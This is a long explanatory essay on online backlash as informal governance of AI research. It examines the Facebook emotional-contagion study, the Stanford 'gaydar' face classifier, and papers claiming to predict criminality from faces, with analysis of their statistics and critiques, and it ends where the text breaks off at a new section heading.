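# Online backlash as informal governance of AI research

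## How public criticism can act as a rule for researchers

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish quickly and openly, and much of the criticism of their work is also quick and public. Online backlash is a burst of public criticism, on social platforms or blogs or in open letters, that targets a piece of research or its authors and damages their reputation. It can start within hours of the release of a paper, dataset or model. The critics cannot fine anyone or forbid anything, but authors sometimes retitle a paper or take down a dataset after an outcry. This is a form of informal governance, which steers conduct through reputation, norms and social pressure, without binding rules or official sanctions.

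Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranked the ways of controlling risky publications from strict to loose, starting with laws and export controls, followed by guidelines and risk assessments before publication, and ending with codes of conduct and whistle-blowing channels. His table leaves out public criticism, a form of control that anyone with a social media account can exercise on the day a paper appears. In AI, that is often before any referee has approved the work.

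### The route from preprint to peer review

Traditionally, referees review a journal paper before it is published. AI researchers, however, commonly post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on the free archive arXiv. They or their employer then announce it on X (formerly Twitter), perhaps with a press release or a demo that anyone can try. One of Hagendorff's examples is Grover, a web page where the Allen Institute for AI let visitors generate fake news about any topic.

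Papers are often public before conference reviewers have judged them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors had put over a quarter of the 2023 submissions to ICML, one of the field's main conferences, on arXiv before the submission deadline, and over half before they saw their reviews. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reports that two widely followed X accounts shared thousands of papers between 2018 and 2023, and that half of the posts went out within 24 hours of the paper reaching arXiv.

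Preprint archives lack the oversight of a journal's editors or a conference's programme committee. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) treats this gap as unresolved. A stranger on X who spots a problem in a preprint may therefore be the first outsider to have looked for one.

### What ethics boards leave out

Researchers who experiment on people need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee usually based at a university. In the United States, these boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, and an AI project can fall outside it in several ways. According to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the regulation covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines a "human subject" as a living individual about whom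 an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. It exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is already public. A team that trains a classifier on photographs from public web pages, without interacting with anyone, may never face a full review.

Under the regulation, even a board that reviews a study "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It can consider whether the study might hurt a volunteer, but not what a police force or a stalker might later do with the finished model.

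Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, write that the boards at Stanford, their own university, do not regard a study of an algorithm as human subjects research, so most AI research goes ahead without board review. Oversight looks patchy even where people do take part. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, cite a count of 703 papers at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 that used paid online workers. Only 14 mentioned review or exemption by a board, though boards may have looked at some of the others. Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole in some universities' policies: one team can collect data on workers and release it without names for another team to analyse, and neither team needs the review that the whole project would have needed.

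SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on rules for human research, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that review boards consider people whom a study puts at risk without enrolling them. It notes that many boards already do. But the committee acknowledges that the system doesn't cover research on data without identities, although the published findings can harm whole groups. Much AI research uses such data.

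Private laboratories may face no outside ethics board, because the Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, as Kaushik and colleagues explain. Some companies have set up their own reviews. Microsoft has run a broader ethics review since 2013, which considers effects on communities as well as individuals. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues persuaded an AI funding programme to withhold grant money until applicants had been through an Ethics and Society Review. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that it had influenced the design of their project. That figure is self-reported by people whose funding depended on going through the review. Still, the panel raised its objections before the work began, whereas a critic on X usually raises them after the work is finished, when researchers have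 most to lose by changing it.

### The steps of a backlash

A typical backlash begins with a claim that most people see only as an abstract, a striking figure or a demo. Critics with large followings repost it with their objection attached, so many readers see the objection first. Journalists report the dispute and ask the authors and their employer for comment. By then, some organisation with a reputation to protect (a journal, an employer, a platform that hosts the data) has to respond.

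In 2014, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading journal, published an experiment in which Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors altered the news feeds of hundreds of thousands of Facebook users. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive posts themselves, and more negative ones. According to "Emotional Contagion" in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, people were outraged mainly because participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service and no independent body had given the study a meaningful ethical review.

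Retraction Watch, a news site about corrections in science, reported at the time that journalists had pressed the journal's editor on who approved the Facebook study. One of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails from the public. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) describes how Facebook and the lead author both apologised, and how the reaction surprised everyone it was aimed at, including the journal.

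PNAS responded with an expression of concern, a formal notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. The notice described a gap in oversight. Cornell University's board had decided it was not responsible for the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes, and Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. The editors nevertheless called the data collection a matter of concern.

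Few papers attract enough attention online to provoke a backlash, and the cases that people remember are a small and unusual sample. *GitScholar* (2026), a study of the attention that AI papers attract online, draws on an older collection of tweets about arXiv papers. After filtering, the collection held 70,000 tweets about 52,000 papers, or little more than one tweet per paper.

### Why reputation has force in this field

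Attention on X seems to benefit AI researchers, and Weissburg and colleagues tried to measure how much. They looked for accounts that regularly share new preprints, have a large audience and do not mainly promote their own work. Only two qualified, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who had shared 9,171 and 1,273 papers. The team tried to match each paper with one that neither had shared, from the same venue and year, by a similar number of authors with similar citation records, and on the closest topic a text-comparison model could find. They found matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

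AK's papers had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their twins. For Komatsuzaki the figures were 31 and 12.

People who share papers pick good or fashionable ones, of course, so the gap might reflect the papers and not the posts. Weissburg and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second outcome, one that quality should affect but a post on X should not: the scores that conference reviewers gave. Let Y be 1 if a paper's citations exceed a chosen percentile and 0 if not, and let N be the same for its review score. The estimated effect of sharing is

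(average of Y − N among shared papers) − (average of Y − N among unshared papers).

If shared papers were simply better, they would lead on both N and Y, and the correction would subtract that part of their lead. Without the correction, sharing was associated with a higher chance of reaching the top half for citations (by 19 percentage points), the top quarter (16 points) and the top tenth (9 points). With the correction, the estimates were smaller but still above zero.

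Weissburg and colleagues designed their study carefully, but review scores are a rough stand-in for quality and existed for only 939 of the matched pairs. The matching would also miss hype that impresses readers but not reviewers. Randomised trials in other fields, which they cite, found that tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations, and *GitScholar* reports only a weak link between engagement on Twitter and later citations of AI papers. The two accounts in the study may be exceptions because so many people in the field follow them. More importantly here, the study measures favourable attention. It does not show that criticism reduces an author's citations, and a notorious paper may even gain some from its critics. It does support the more modest premise that a few prominent accounts can affect whose work gets read, which gives authors a reason to care what such accounts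 post about them.

Public posts also carry weight because machine learning has few official places to say that a paper is wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that a journal can force a retraction or attach a correction, while the largest conferences generally have no editorial board with that power. Critics use less suitable channels or say nothing. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but wrote this up only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value such a publication.

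Some researchers dispute papers on blogs and social media, a practice Schaeffer and colleagues call "Digital Frontier Justice". No independent expert checks the accusations, and the outcome can depend on who has more followers. Disputes turn personal, and researchers who are not on the platform are left out. A false accusation can discredit sound work, while researchers whose work is bad can point to its peer review, deny everything and wait for people to lose interest.

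They propose a conference track for peer-reviewed refutations, in which the criticised authors would have a say. They admit that refuters also make mistakes, and mention a team that had to revise its attack on another group's method after finding errors in its own experiments. They also admit that much of their case rests on anecdote and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. Journals may not do much better. Li (2025), in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, describes serious errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers and asks for a similar platform.

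There are few formal ways to deal with scientific error, and even fewer to deal with a correct paper that injures people who had no part in it. Some conferences have written ethics rules, but there is little else. Critics therefore put pressure on whoever can act, which in practice means the authors, their employer, or the site that hosts the files.

### Possible outcomes, and a test for cause

An outcry over a piece of research can end in several ways, and more than one can follow from the same episode.

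| Outcome | What happens | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Authors, a journal or a host take down the paper, data, model or demo | Removal notices, archived copies |
| Reframing | The title, claims, caveats or stated purpose change; the data, methods and results do not | Differences between dated versions |
| Deterrence of others | Researchers drop or avoid work because they expect criticism that the critics intend and can justify | Researchers' own accounts, a fall in papers of that kind |
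| Displacement | The criticised work continues with other authors, in other venues, or as copies outside the original authors' control | Later papers, re-uploads |
| Chilling effect | Researchers avoid legitimate work, or stay silent about it, for fear of attack | Interviews and surveys, including those on harassment |
| New formal rule | A conference, journal, company or public body adopts a binding requirement | The rule's text and its stated reasons |
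| No effect | The work stays as it was and others build on it as before | Unchanged versions, steady follow-up work |

Withdrawn work often continues elsewhere. Hagendorff gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped offering it shortly after release, but people could still use it through various online platforms. Researchers often cite such cases as a reason not to hold back at all, since somebody else will do the work anyway. Hagendorff replies that somebody else only might, and that restraint can spread by imitation just as carelessness can. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer may differ by kind of research.

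Deterrence and the chilling effect are harder to tell apart, because both keep papers from being written and look the same from outside. They differ in whether the abandoned work was legitimate, which is usually what critics and authors disagree about.

To attribute any of these outcomes to backlash, one has to know what changed, when, and what else could explain it. Dates resolve much of this. arXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, so a title softened two days after a backlash on X is easy to find. The backlash did not cause a change that the authors had already announced or a referee had already requested. Other possible explanations are that an employer's lawyers had their own concerns or that the field moved on to newer methods.

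The Facebook case passes this test for only one outcome, the notice of concern in PNAS. The researchers had told the journal about the Cornell board's decision when they prepared the paper for publication, but the editors published the notice only after the public outcry, so the outcry probably caused it. The notice does not show whether the outcry also changed how companies experiment on their users.

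Weissburg and colleagues could compare thousands of papers with closely matched ones. A single controversy has no such control group, and the nearest substitute is a similar paper that drew no outcry. Such papers are often available because critics target some authors and spare others whose work is much the same. This selective targeting is hard on the authors who are criticized, but it lets an observer see what happened to comparable work that drew no criticism.

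## The "gaydar" classifier, 2017

Critics of the Facebook experiment had objected to how it treated the users it studied, but a Stanford University paper in September 2017 angered people mainly because of what others might do with it. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at the university's business school, and Yilun Wang, a computer scientist, reported that software shown photographs of a gay person and a straight person could tell which was which far more often than human judges could. Critics feared that governments would use such software to hunt for gay people, and that it would mislabel many others. Ethics boards do not consider long-range effects of this kind.

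Many critics also saw the Stanford paper as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character or inner traits from facial features. Vincent (2017), in *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’*, traces physiognomy to ancient Greece and describes how it fed the scientific racism of the 19th and 20th centuries. The objection predated the Stanford paper. In late 2016 two computer scientists in China claimed in a paper that they could identify criminals from ID photographs, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell responded with a widely shared essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*.

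### From dating profiles to a classifier

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used public profiles from an American dating website. According to The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, the first press report on the work, they downloaded about 300,000 photos of some 75,000 men and women. They kept only photos showing a single face, large and clear enough to analyse, and balanced the groups by sex and orientation. That left 35,326 photos of 14,776 people, all white. They counted anyone seeking a same-sex partner as gay.

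Wang and Kosinski ran each photo through VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. It turns a face into a long list of numbers, a "faceprint". They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to assign a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum gave a probability that the person was gay. They tested the model on people whose photos they had not used to set the weights. Each test paired a gay person with a straight person of the same sex, and the model had to choose which one was gay. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, did the same.

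| Correct choices between one gay and one straight person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photo of each person | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five photos of each person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |

Some newspapers, including The Guardian (Levin, 2017, *New AI can guess whether gay or straight from photograph*), reported 74% accuracy for women with one photo. The Economist printed 71% in the same week, which is the figure in the journal. The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (2017) gives 74% for a different test, which compared gay men's Facebook photos with straight men's dating photos. The researchers had found the gay men on Facebook through pages they liked, such as "I love being Gay", so this was a fairly easy group to tell apart.

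### What 81% means

The classifier's 81% figure for men is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man, a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). Every test paired one gay and one straight face, so a coin flip would have scored 50%. Headlines gave the mistaken impression that the software could look at one man and identify his sexual orientation correctly four times in five.

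To get from pairs to individuals, one needs an assumption about how the scores spread. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation, and let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random gay man's score and a random straight man's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

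AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.81 gives d ≈ 1.24. A cut-off midway between the averages lies d/2 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations from each of them, so it classes Φ(0.62), or about 73%, of each group correctly.

In a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the classifier would correctly flag about 51 of the gay men and wrongly flag about 249 of the 930 straight men. Only 17% of the men it flagged would be gay. That is better than the 7% expected from picking men at random, but the classifier would make about 268 mistakes, while labeling all 1,000 men straight would produce only 70.

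A stricter cut-off flags fewer straight men and misses more gay ones. Wang and Kosinski tried this on 1,000 men with at least five photos each, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. These results are close to the 44, 22 and 9 that an AUC of 0.91 predicts, assuming normally distributed scores. Someone could therefore use such data to make a short list of men who were probably gay, at least with photos like these, though the men in this test had already stated on a dating site whom they were looking for.

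Critics also got the arithmetic wrong. William Cox, a psychologist who studies stereotypes, calculated for The New York Times that if 5% of people are gay, a scan with 91% accuracy would be wrong about almost two-thirds of the people it flagged as gay. He treated 91% as the share of people the scan classifies correctly, but with a midway cut-off that share is nearer 83%. About four-fifths of the people flagged would then be straight, so Cox understated how often the scan would be wrong about them.

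### The backlash, day by day

Kosinski told Morgan (2018), in the Times Higher Education profile *Michal Kosinski*, that he had held the paper back for a year because he worried about hate and about keeping his job. Two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), also knew of the work in advance. According to Inside Higher Ed, they said that on a conference call months earlier they had warned the authors and Stanford against overstating the results, to no avail.

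The Economist broke the story in its issue dated 9 September 2017, and The Guardian followed by the evening of 7 September. Kosinski told The Economist that he wanted to warn policymakers about the power of machine vision. He asked the magazine not to name the dating site, to discourage copycats. AlterNet (2017) reported that he also declined The Guardian's request to test the algorithm.

On Friday 8 September, GLAAD and HRC issued a joint statement, reprinted in Towle (2017), *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study*. They called on Stanford and the media to expose the research as dangerous and flawed, and asked journalists to report its weaknesses and Stanford to distance itself from "junk science". They did not ask the journal to drop the paper. Their criticisms had substance, since the sample included no people of colour and no bisexual people, and it came from a site where people choose photos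 to attract partners. But they wrongly stated that the study had not been peer reviewed. At least one outlet complied within days. Thorpe, writing for Bustle, added an update and revised the article to fit the two groups' guidelines.

Academics joined in over the weekend. Greggor Mattson, a sociologist at Oberlin College, published a blog post titled "Artificial Intelligence Discovers Gayface. Sigh.", which placed the study in a long line of failed attempts to show that gay people's bodies are different. Others objected to the research question itself. Keele University's *Using AI to determine queer sexuality is misconceived and dangerous* warns that such studies encourage people to think of being gay as something science might explain or, worse, "cure".

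By Monday 11 September Kosinski and Wang had replied, accusing GLAAD and HRC of a smear campaign. They accepted that the paper could be wrong but insisted that only replication could show it. They also pointed to a tension in the statement, in which GLAAD said that technology cannot identify anyone's sexual orientation while HRC warned that a brutal regime might use this research to do so. The two claims conflict less than they seem to because, as Vincent argued, people who believe that a test works will use it, and a bad test can get the wrong people arrested.

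On 12 September, *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a post on another blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, said that probably the biggest criticism of the paper was the authors' refusal to identify the source of the data. Their caution in not naming the dating site made copying harder, but also checking.

That same week, one of the journal's editors, Shinobu Kitayama, said an ethical review was under way, according to The Outline's *That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review*. The American Psychological Association (APA), which publishes the journal, finished the review within days. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* reported on 19 September that the study had passed. The APA had checked documents from the authors to confirm that Stanford's ethics board had vetted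 the study. It did not judge whether anyone should do such research. An APA representative later denied that the uproar had prompted an ethical review, but acknowledged an extra paperwork step. Since the paper had already passed peer review, the outcry is the most likely reason for that step, which required little of the authors.

Stanford did not distance itself from the paper. Paul Pfleiderer, a senior associate dean at the business school, described it as peer-reviewed research whose findings were a matter for scholars to debate.

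The personal consequences were more serious. Kosinski told The New York Times that he had met with campus police "because of the number of death threats", and Morgan reports that an officer stood guard outside his door. Some exchanges were more useful. The teachers of Calling Bullshit, a university course on spotting misleading statistics, revised their case study *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) on 19 September and thanked Kosinski for his feedback.

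### Face shape or eyeshadow?

The most thorough criticism came from Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked at Google, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studied first impressions. The three had also written the essay on physiognomy. They asked what the classifier might have picked up and left the ethics to others.

Wang and Kosinski argued that much of the signal lay in the shape of the face. On average, gay men in their sample had narrower jaws and longer noses, and lesbians had larger jaws. The researchers linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to hormones in the womb influences both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes.

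In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell tested a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, using 77 yes/no questions about appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Gay men wore glasses more often than straight men and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the gap disappeared among men in their forties, which fits an explanation based on fashion better than one based on hormones.

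They then repeated the pairwise test with survey answers instead of photos. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was the straight one, and flipping a coin if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 71% for the classifier. Guessing by height, which differs slightly between the groups, was right 51% of the time.

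The differences in jaws and noses might have a similar explanation. A photo taken from below makes the chin look bigger and the forehead smaller, and the average faces in the Stanford paper look as if straight men had held the camera lower and straight women higher. VGG-Face doesn't fully ignore camera angle and expression, although it should. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used its output to tell happy from neutral faces 92% of the time, and to pick out every face that was turned to the right.

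The survey is strong evidence that grooming and camera angle could produce accuracy like the classifier's, but weaker evidence that they did, because it covered different people and contained no photos. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also reported no such score for men, on whom the classifier was more accurate. Wang and Kosinski had some evidence against this explanation. Their *Author Note*, a set of replies to critics that they were still updating in 2022, reports that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. But if camera angle changes the apparent shape of the chin, it also changes the outline.

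Photos taken under controlled conditions would avoid this problem, but earlier studies of human judges had conflicting results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite work in which people did no better than chance when pose, lighting and makeup were the same for everyone. Nicholas Rule, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told The New York Times that he had consistently found clues to sexuality in faces, both in laboratory photos and in dating profiles. Rule, who is gay, also advised taking the Stanford results with "a tablespoon of salt".

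Kosinski and Wang's best reply was that the cause of the classifier's accuracy hardly matters for their purpose. If software can identify gay people from eyeshadow and glasses, their privacy is still at risk, and few people would change their whole style to hide. This is a good defence of the study as a warning about privacy, but it doesn't support the claim about hormones.

### Was it a warning?

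Kosinski compared himself to someone who announces that a virus is deadly and gets blamed for the deaths. He argued that companies and governments were already working on such tools and that he had only combined free software with public data. He had in mind a precedent from 2013, when he and two colleagues showed that Facebook "likes" could reveal people's personality, politics and sexual orientation. Within weeks Facebook made likes private by default, and the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the study prompted the change.

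He had already given this motive to The Economist in the first report, before the outcry. In September 2017 KQED quoted another claim from the paper, that the results "provide strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory. Many scientists found this claim the hardest to accept. Philip Cohen, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that people who are out, and who choose photos to find partners, are a poor basis for conclusions about biology. He did not consider the topic off-limits, but he thought the authors should have declared in the paper that they would not help anyone identify people without their consent.

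The journal version appeared in early 2018 with the same title and headline accuracy figures that the press had reported in September. Its abstract, as reproduced in MindBlog's *Computerized Gaydar* (2018), still includes the claim that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", along with the warning about privacy. The authors softened the claim in their separate notes, which as of 2022 described the study as "not about sexual orientation or its origins". Criticism of the hormone claim probably prompted this reframing, which anyone who reads only the paper will miss.

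### Replications and a dispute over the data

In *A Replication Study* (2018), a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, John Leuner rebuilt two of the original models with new data and concluded that they could predict sexual orientation. Dawei Wang (2022), writing in the journal that had faced the uproar, found that masking or blurring a photo did not reliably hide a person's orientation. He wanted companies and governments, not individuals, to be responsible for protecting privacy. Kosinski and Yilun Wang cite both studies as successful replications. Both support the claim that photos carry some signal, but neither shows that it lies in the bones of the face, since a signal that survives blurring might just as well come from hair or lighting.

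There are also doubts about the original data. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticised gaydar research in a 2018 article with Mattson and Dan Simpson, passed on an anonymous psychologist's complaint in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on his blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The psychologist's collaborator had shuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski shared online five million times and applied the paper's selection procedure each time. The procedure always left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, while the paper reports 3,947. On a later version of the files, the AUC after one shuffle was below 0.57, not far from chance.

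Gelman, who had not checked the analysis himself, doubted the complaint's claim that deliberate ordering of the data was the only explanation. The authors had removed some variables and added noise, though only a small amount, to protect the people in the photos. A shuffling mistake that separated faces from their labels would also push the AUC towards 0.5. The complaint therefore casts doubt on the published accuracy but does not disprove it. It came years after the backlash and rests on data that the authors had made public.

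### Did it put researchers off?

Kosinski told Morgan that after the reaction he got, "none of my students will ever do a similar thing". If so, that would be deterrence or a chilling effect. But he made this prediction just after receiving death threats, and he named no project that a student had dropped. He also continued this kind of research himself. In 2017 he had told The Economist that similar systems might learn to spot political views, and in 2021 he published a study that inferred political orientation from faces.

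The idea that faces reveal sexual orientation predates the outcry. In their 2018 article, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson describe years of enthusiastic press coverage of human "gaydar", including a 2005 undergraduate thesis that Psychology Today presented as proof that some people really have it. Wang and Kosinski made a similar claim about a machine, and much of the anger was probably because a machine can process millions of photos.

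Researchers have continued to study faces and character, and critics have responded quickly to some of this work. After Safra and colleagues trained software in 2020 to rate how trustworthy people looked in historical portraits, Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, criticized both the method and its resemblance to physiognomy. In September 2026, Dolan (2026), in *The shape of a leader's face*, reported for a psychology news site on a study which found that world leaders with wider faces were slightly more likely to start military conflicts. The study used the ratio of a face's width to its height. Two weeks earlier, on the same site, Petrova (2026), in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*, had reported that this ratio does not differ between men and women, which makes it a poor sign of male dominance.

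Some AI researchers now describe such work more cautiously. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) introduces *GlanceFace*, a system that estimates personality from a photo. The paper states that the output reflects how a person comes across, not what the person is like, and that nobody should use it for high-stakes decisions. Other researchers study the tendency to judge people by their faces as a fault in AI models. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, describes research showing that popular chatbots rely on arbitrary facial features to judge who is trustworthy or competent.

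The closest recent parallel to the Stanford study is an economics paper, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), which used software to estimate five personality traits from the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 business school graduates. It reported that this "Photo Big 5" predicted pay, seniority and career moves. Gizmodo called it the latest entry in the "AI phrenology portfolio" and compared it with software that claims to detect sexuality or criminality. The economics blog Marginal Revolution covered it favorably.

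The abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2025 described the measure as "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", with a caveat about discrimination and autonomy. The 2026 version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Guenzel and colleagues, ends by recommending the measure for academic research on labour markets and treating its growing use in screening job applicants as an ethical concern. The critics may have caused this change, but so could the new results the authors added on how people sort into occupations, or ordinary comments from colleagues. The authors kept the title and the method of reading personality from a photo.

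## Papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces

Between 2016 and 2020, three teams said they had built software that could guess from a face whether someone was a criminal. People worried that a hostile government might use software that guesses who is gay, but this software had a more obvious customer, the police. Critics attacked all three teams. One team's paper is still online, another team retracted its paper, and a publisher rejected the third. The critics might count the retraction and the rejection as wins, but the dates and stated reasons make it hard to tell whether the criticism caused them.

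### Identity photos from China, 2016

The essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes* responded to *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, a preprint that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted in November 2016. They had collected 1,856 identity photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars, and counted 730 of the men as criminals. Of those 730 photos, 330 came from notices of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The other 1,126 photos came from the web.

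Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and trained four kinds of classifier. The best was a convolutional neural network, a model that learns for itself which visual patterns matter. It was right 89.51% of the time, whereas labeling every face "not a criminal" would have been right 61% of the time. They also reported that, on average, the criminals' upper lips were 23% more curved, the inner corners of their eyes were 6% closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller.

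The press was scathing. The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016) called Wu and Zhang's paper "enough to make phrenology seem quaint". The most useful criticism came from *Criminal machine learning*, by the teachers of Calling Bullshit, a university course on misleading statistics. They pointed out that people usually choose web portraits to make a good impression, while police departments have no such aim. A smile widens the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three facial differences the paper reported. In the six sample photos that Wu and Zhang printed, the criminals frown or scowl and the other men smile faintly. The teachers acknowledged that they had only those six photos and some composite faces to go on.

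Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out other explanations. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifiers had not just memorised the photos. When they added visual noise to drown out traces of particular cameras, the network still scored 77%. But neither test rules out the possibility that the classifiers were detecting smiles, because noise does not remove a smile, and shuffling the labels breaks their link with facial expression as well as with crime.

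In May 2017, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang added a reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, to the front of their paper, *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They complained of "name calling", but regretted using the word "physiognomy" and called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as ground truth. They had not been able to control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could. They also opposed any practical use of the method. In response to the criticism that the non-criminals were smiling in their photos, they wrote that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, not as smiling, but a relaxed look is still an expression rather than a facial shape.

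They accused journalists of ignoring how rare criminals are. With a crime rate of 0.36%, a classifier that catches 89% of criminals and wrongly flags 7% of other men gives

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

as the chance that a flagged man will break the law. The exact figure is doubtful, because they used China's overall crime rate in place of the share of adult men who commit crimes. Still, the point is sound, as the gaydar figures showed.

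This was reframing, and the backlash plainly caused it, since the reply addresses the critics' points one by one. The paper itself did not change. Its abstract still includes the claim that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces, and its counts of violent and non-violent offenders still add up to 771 instead of 730. The reply's claim that the authors only wanted to see whether a machine could form humanlike first impressions does not fit the experiment very well, because the labels came from police and court records, not from anyone's impressions. Wu had sounded more confident in November 2016, when he told Motherboard, in a report that the AI Incident Database reprints, that human bias wasn't involved.

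Wu and Zhang wanted more photos of convicted men for their research, and thought the publicity might have ended their chances of getting them.

### Mugshots and a retraction, 2020

Wu and Zhang posted their preprint without peer review, but a similar paper by Hashemi and Hall (2020), *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, passed peer review at Springer Nature's *Journal of Big Data*. Hashemi and Hall were inspired by Cesare Lombroso, the 19th-century Italian doctor who believed that criminals are born with telltale features. They trained a network on 10,000 grey-scale faces, half of them mugshots from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) database and half from five research collections of ordinary faces. It reached 97% accuracy. Women made up only 4% of the mugshots but 25% of the other photos, so Hashemi and Hall repeated the test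 with men alone and got much the same result. That was a sensible check, but it did not address a bigger difference between the two sets of photos.

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) listed further differences between the mugshots and the other faces. The mugshots were printed photographs, digitised with a single model of camera and saved in a format that loses no detail. The other faces came from many cameras and were saved in a format that discards some detail, and Hashemi and Hall had converted them from colour. A network could score highly by detecting any of these differences without using the face itself. Hashemi and Hall also reported 8,401 mugshots, but NIST describes a collection of 3,248 images of 1,573 people, and Bowyer and colleagues could not explain the gap.

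They then ran their own test. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of a set of frontal faces, 1,721 from the NIST mugshots and 1,721 from another research collection. The classifier used the directions of edges in small patches of each picture. On the remaining photos it told "criminals" from "non-criminals" with 95.86% accuracy, close to Hashemi and Hall's result. Next they gave it 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected few if any convicted criminals, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

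The experiment shows that the source of the photos alone can produce such a score, though it does not prove that Hashemi and Hall's network relied on it. Hashemi and Hall had conceded that differences in camera, lighting and background "might have slightly contributed". They never tested their network on photos from a new source, which would have shown how much these differences contributed.

None of this appears in the *Retraction Note* that the journal published later in 2020. The only reason Hashemi and Hall gave for withdrawing the paper was that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval before a study using human biometric data. The notice does not address whether the reported 97% accuracy was real.

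Hashemi and Hall knew from the start that they had no ethics approval, so something must have made this matter after publication. Criticism is the most likely reason, much as it was for the notice on the Facebook experiment, but the evidence is thin. Bowyer and colleagues submitted their critique on 4 June 2020 and learned from Hashemi or Hall during its review that the pair had agreed with the journal to retract the paper. An ethics committee might not have stopped the study anyway, since research on public photographs often escapes full review. Citing the missing approval allowed the journal to remove the paper without anyone having to decide whether its science was wrong.

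### The Harrisburg press release and the letter

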